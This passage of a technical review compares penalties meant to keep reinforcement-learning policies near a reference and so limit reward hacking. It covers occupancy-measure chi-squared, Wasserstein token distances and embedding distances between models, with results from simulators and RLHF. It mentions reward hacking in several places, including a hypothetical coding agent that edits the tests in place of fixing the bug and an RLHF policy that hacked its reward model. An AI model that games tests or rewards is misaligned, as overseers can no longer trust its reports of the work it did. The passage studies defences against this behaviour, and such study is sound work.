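The method runs the policy and the reference in the environment and trains a discriminator network to predict which of the two produced each state-action pair. If a pair is three times as common under the policy as under the reference, the best prediction is odds of 3 to 1 that the policy produced it. With enough training, the network's output $\hat d(s,a)$ approaches the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the policy's behaviour then gives an estimate, $\hat\chi^2$, of the chi-squared divergence. The policy trains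 on the proxy reward minus $\lambda e^{\hat d}/\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After each policy update, the method collects new behaviour and retrains the discriminator.

In the insulin simulator, where the two could be compared, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact log-ratio. However, the exponential makes training unstable, so the penalty had to be clipped to prevent numerical errors that made training fail. The method also requires running the reference in the environment again in every round, which would take a lot of compute for an agent with long tasks.

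### Results in simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in four simulated environments and in RLHF. Besides traffic and insulin, they simulated a pandemic, where the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out the political consequences. In the fourth environment, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered to the robot. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

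| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL between state–action occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared between state–action occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
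| None, trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The insulin results are the clearest evidence for measuring outcomes. Both action penalties prevented the disastrous results of training without a penalty, but neither improved on the reference. The occupancy penalties closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from comparing occupancies rather than actions, since replacing KL with chi-squared raised the score only from −48.9 to −47.6. Chi-squared mattered more in the tomato environment, and every penalty worked fairly well in the traffic environment.

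For these scores, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each kind of penalty, but a developer doesn't have the true reward. On the insulin task, only three of the seven strengths they tried for the chi-squared penalty on state–action occupancies beat the reference. Theorem 5.1 suggests $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ for a developer who knows $r$, and $\lambda=\tilde\sigma$ is a cautious choice for any $r$. But the cautious choice scored −113.3 on the insulin task, well below the reference. In theory, the best policy under that penalty can't be worse than the reference, so the training or the estimated divergence probably fell short of what the theorem assumes.

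The RLHF experiment used a 70-million-parameter reward model to fine-tune a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The reference scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The median was 16.81 ± 0.27 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 ± 0.07 with the best chi-squared penalty, which are too close to separate. Chi-squared was more consistent across the five policies trained with it, which beat the reference in 52% to 54% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini. The policies trained with KL ranged from 12% to 54% because one of them hacked the reward.

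The RLHF runs may not have tested reverse KL. Laidlaw and colleagues put the K3 estimator into the loss, which, by Tang and Munos's analysis, gives the gradient of forward KL in the single-step case. The same calculation for Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared estimator gives the gradient of forward KL plus half of chi-squared. If this is right, the comparison shows the benefit of adding chi-squared to a forward KL penalty.

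### Chatbots, agents and plans

The RLHF experiment has no separate results for occupancy penalties because the two kinds of distance are the same there. A chatbot that answers a single prompt takes only one action, its response, and the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this setting any f-divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between responses. For KL, the result also holds if each token counts as an action, since exactly one sequence of tokens produces each text.

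They expect the two distances to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but this depends on what counts as a state. If a state is the whole transcript, including tool outputs, only one sequence of actions and outputs leads to each state. The probability of a tool's output is the same for both models, so it cancels from the ratio, and the KL between occupancies again equals the discounted total KL between actions. The distances differ only if the state omits some of the history, for instance by including the final contents of the files but not the commands that produced them.

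A common intuition is that KL penalties constrain a model's sentences but not its plans, so they prevent gibberish but do little to stop fluent, sensible-looking paragraphs that end in a reward hack. Suppose a coding agent is supposed to fix a bug, and the reference model edits the tests instead in 2% of attempts. A policy that always edits the tests can have a KL divergence from it as low as 3.9 nats. Over a 20,000-token attempt, that averages about 0.0002 nats per token, and every sentence can read exactly like the reference model's.

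A more optimistic argument is that if a policy changes its action probabilities only slightly, and mostly towards actions that have already succeeded, it is unlikely to try a bizarre solution just because it predicts a high reward. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate records won't normally delete the whole database if the reference model almost never does anything similar.

Both arguments are right about some plans. KL restrains a plan to the extent that its steps are improbable under the reference model, regardless of the harm it would do. It therefore restrains deleting the database, which is improbable as well as harmful, more than editing the tests, which is a shortcut that people also take. An occupancy penalty could help with the tests if the state recorded whether the agent had changed them, but not if it recorded only whether they passed.

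### Moving probability between similar words

Other researchers have kept the token-by-token comparison but changed what counts as a large difference. The usual KL penalty treats replacing "big" with "large" like any other change of token. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) replaces KL with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

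Their example is a model that describes a picture of a small cat. The reference says "cat", one policy says "kitten" and another says "table". If the three never overlap, KL is infinite for both policies, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. A Wasserstein distance takes a cost $C_{ij}$ for moving probability from token $i$ to token $j$, and finds the cheapest way to move it all:

$$D_W(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}.$$

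Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability moved between tokens $i$ and $j$. Each row of $P$ must add up to the policy's probability for token $i$, and each column to the reference's probability for token $j$. If "kitten" is 0.2 from "cat" and "table" is 1 from "cat", the distances are 0.2 and 1. Na and colleagues measure how far apart two tokens are by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the reference model.

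An exact solution is too slow to compute at every position, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs. The method therefore adds a small term that favours spreading the probability out, which gives the solution a simple form. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds this solution by alternately rescaling the rows to match the policy and the columns to match the reference, and ten rounds were enough. The row factors give a penalty for each token, which the method subtracts from the reward in place of the usual log-ratio. The method also keeps only the 128 most probable tokens from each model and each token's 512 nearest neighbours. With these shortcuts, a training step takes only 2.5% longer than with KL.

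Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. GPT-4 compared its outputs with those of the same model trained with reverse KL:

| Penalty | Wins against reverse KL, summaries | Wins against reverse KL, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 4.0% | 56.4% |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% |
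| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |

Of these penalties, only the Wasserstein penalty beat reverse KL on both tasks. Its win rate on summaries with the larger Gemma-7B was 53.2%, which is close to even. For each penalty, the reported model is the best of several trained with different penalty strengths.

The comparison with the other f-divergences may be unfair. Na and colleagues subtract $\beta f(u)/u$ from the reward for each token, where $u$ is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The average of $f(u)/u$ is the correct divergence, but standard RL algorithms treat the reward as fixed, so their updates leave out how the penalty itself changes with the policy. The missing part averages zero only for reverse KL. Under forward KL, a token that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference does would get a bonus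 of $0.35\beta$, and one it makes half as likely would get a penalty of $1.39\beta$, which pushes the policy further from the reference. Total variation has a similar problem, and these two did worst on summaries. The Wasserstein penalty doesn't have this flaw, so comparing it with reverse KL is more informative.

### Does the Wasserstein penalty capture meaning?

Na and colleagues tested how well each penalty tracked BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They correlated the BERTScore between the policy's and the reference model's responses with the negative of the average penalty. For summaries, the correlation was 0.22 with the Wasserstein penalty and 0.17 with KL. For conversations, it was 0.17 and 0.02. The Wasserstein penalty tracked similarity better, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in similarity. The two penalties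 had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, so they mostly rise and fall together.

The link with meaning is probably weak because the method still compares predictions of the next token. Two answers can make the same point but start with different words, such as "Yes" and "That", whose embeddings may be far apart. Embeddings also tend to be similar for words that people use in similar contexts, including opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". Replacing one with the other in medical advice could add little to the measured distance.

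The Wasserstein distance also gives up some protection against rare events. Na and colleagues count it as an advantage that the distance stays finite when the policy uses a token to which the reference gives zero probability. But if every pair of different tokens had a cost of 1, the exact Wasserstein distance would equal total variation, which gives no special protection against unprecedented behaviour. With unequal costs, the price still depends on how much probability moves and how far, and not on how rare the token was. (The restriction to nearest neighbours may change this for very dissimilar tokens.)

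### Comparing whole responses

Embeddings of complete responses avoid some of these problems. In August 2026, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used them to compare 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Every model answered the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. An embedding model turned each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $E_m[i]$ for model $m$ and prompt $i$. The distance between two models is the average distance between their responses to the same prompt:

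$$D(m,m')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert E_m[i]-E_{m'}[i]\big\rVert_2.$$

For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model came from the same family. GPT-2 was the clear outlier, with an average distance of about 88.5 from the rest. The closest pair, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, were 6.8 apart. Newer models from different families were closer together than older ones.

Qiao and colleagues checked these distances with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of points by how similar the points are within each collection and between the two. They applied it to the token embeddings in each pair of responses. The resulting ranking of model pairs had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the original distances. Distances computed with three other embedding models, one of them 73 times smaller, had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the originals.

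This distance has two properties that KL lacks. It obeys the triangle inequality, so if a policy and a trusted policy are both close to the reference, they must also be close to each other. It also requires only responses, not their probabilities, so a developer could embed answers written by careful people and measure a policy's distance from them without using a reference model as a proxy. Qiao and colleagues compared only language models, so nobody has yet shown how well this would work.

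However, rare behaviour barely changes the average distance. If a harmful answer is 50 away from the usual one and the policy gives it once in 1,000 responses, the average rises by only 0.05. Chance also affects the distance, because Qiao and colleagues used one response per model for each prompt, and two samples from the same model can be some distance apart. They warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply correct behaviour. The two closest models support this, because they came out more than two years apart and differ considerably in ability.

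Qiao and colleagues use the distance to describe finished models, not to train them. If it were used as a penalty, the embedding model would become a second proxy that training could exploit, by favouring responses whose embeddings are close to those of the reference model's responses but that differ in ways the embeddings don't capture. Laidlaw and colleagues' discriminator is also a learned model, but they retrain it as the policy changes, so it may detect new differences.

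### Who decides what counts as a difference?

All of these distances require a decision about which differences matter. For an occupancy measure, that includes choosing what counts as part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on states alone as well as on states and actions together. In the pandemic simulator, ignoring actions improved the best KL result from −11.73 to −10.24. In traffic, it worsened the best chi-squared result from −1.15 to −2.18, which is barely better than the reference. In both cases, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared for state–action occupancies.

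Including more in the state isn't always safer. If a coding agent's state includes every character in every file, reformatting the code counts as a large change. If it includes only the program's output, a hidden security flaw doesn't count. An embedding model also determines which differences count, but less openly, because its training sets which texts are close together and nobody has listed the distinctions it ignores. A developer who knows exactly which outcomes matter could also put them in the reward and rely less on any penalty.

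The distance is also still measured from a reference. In the pandemic simulator, the reference imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used. The best penalised policy scored −10.24, only a little above the reference's −12.26, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. The penalty kept the policy close to the reference's outcomes, which were far from the best available.

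Even when the state records exactly the right thing, the distance doesn't show whether a policy is better or worse than the reference. Suppose a patient's glucose is in the healthy range 70% of the time under the reference controller. A policy that raises this to 90% and one that lowers it to 50% both have a chi-squared divergence of 0.19 from the reference.
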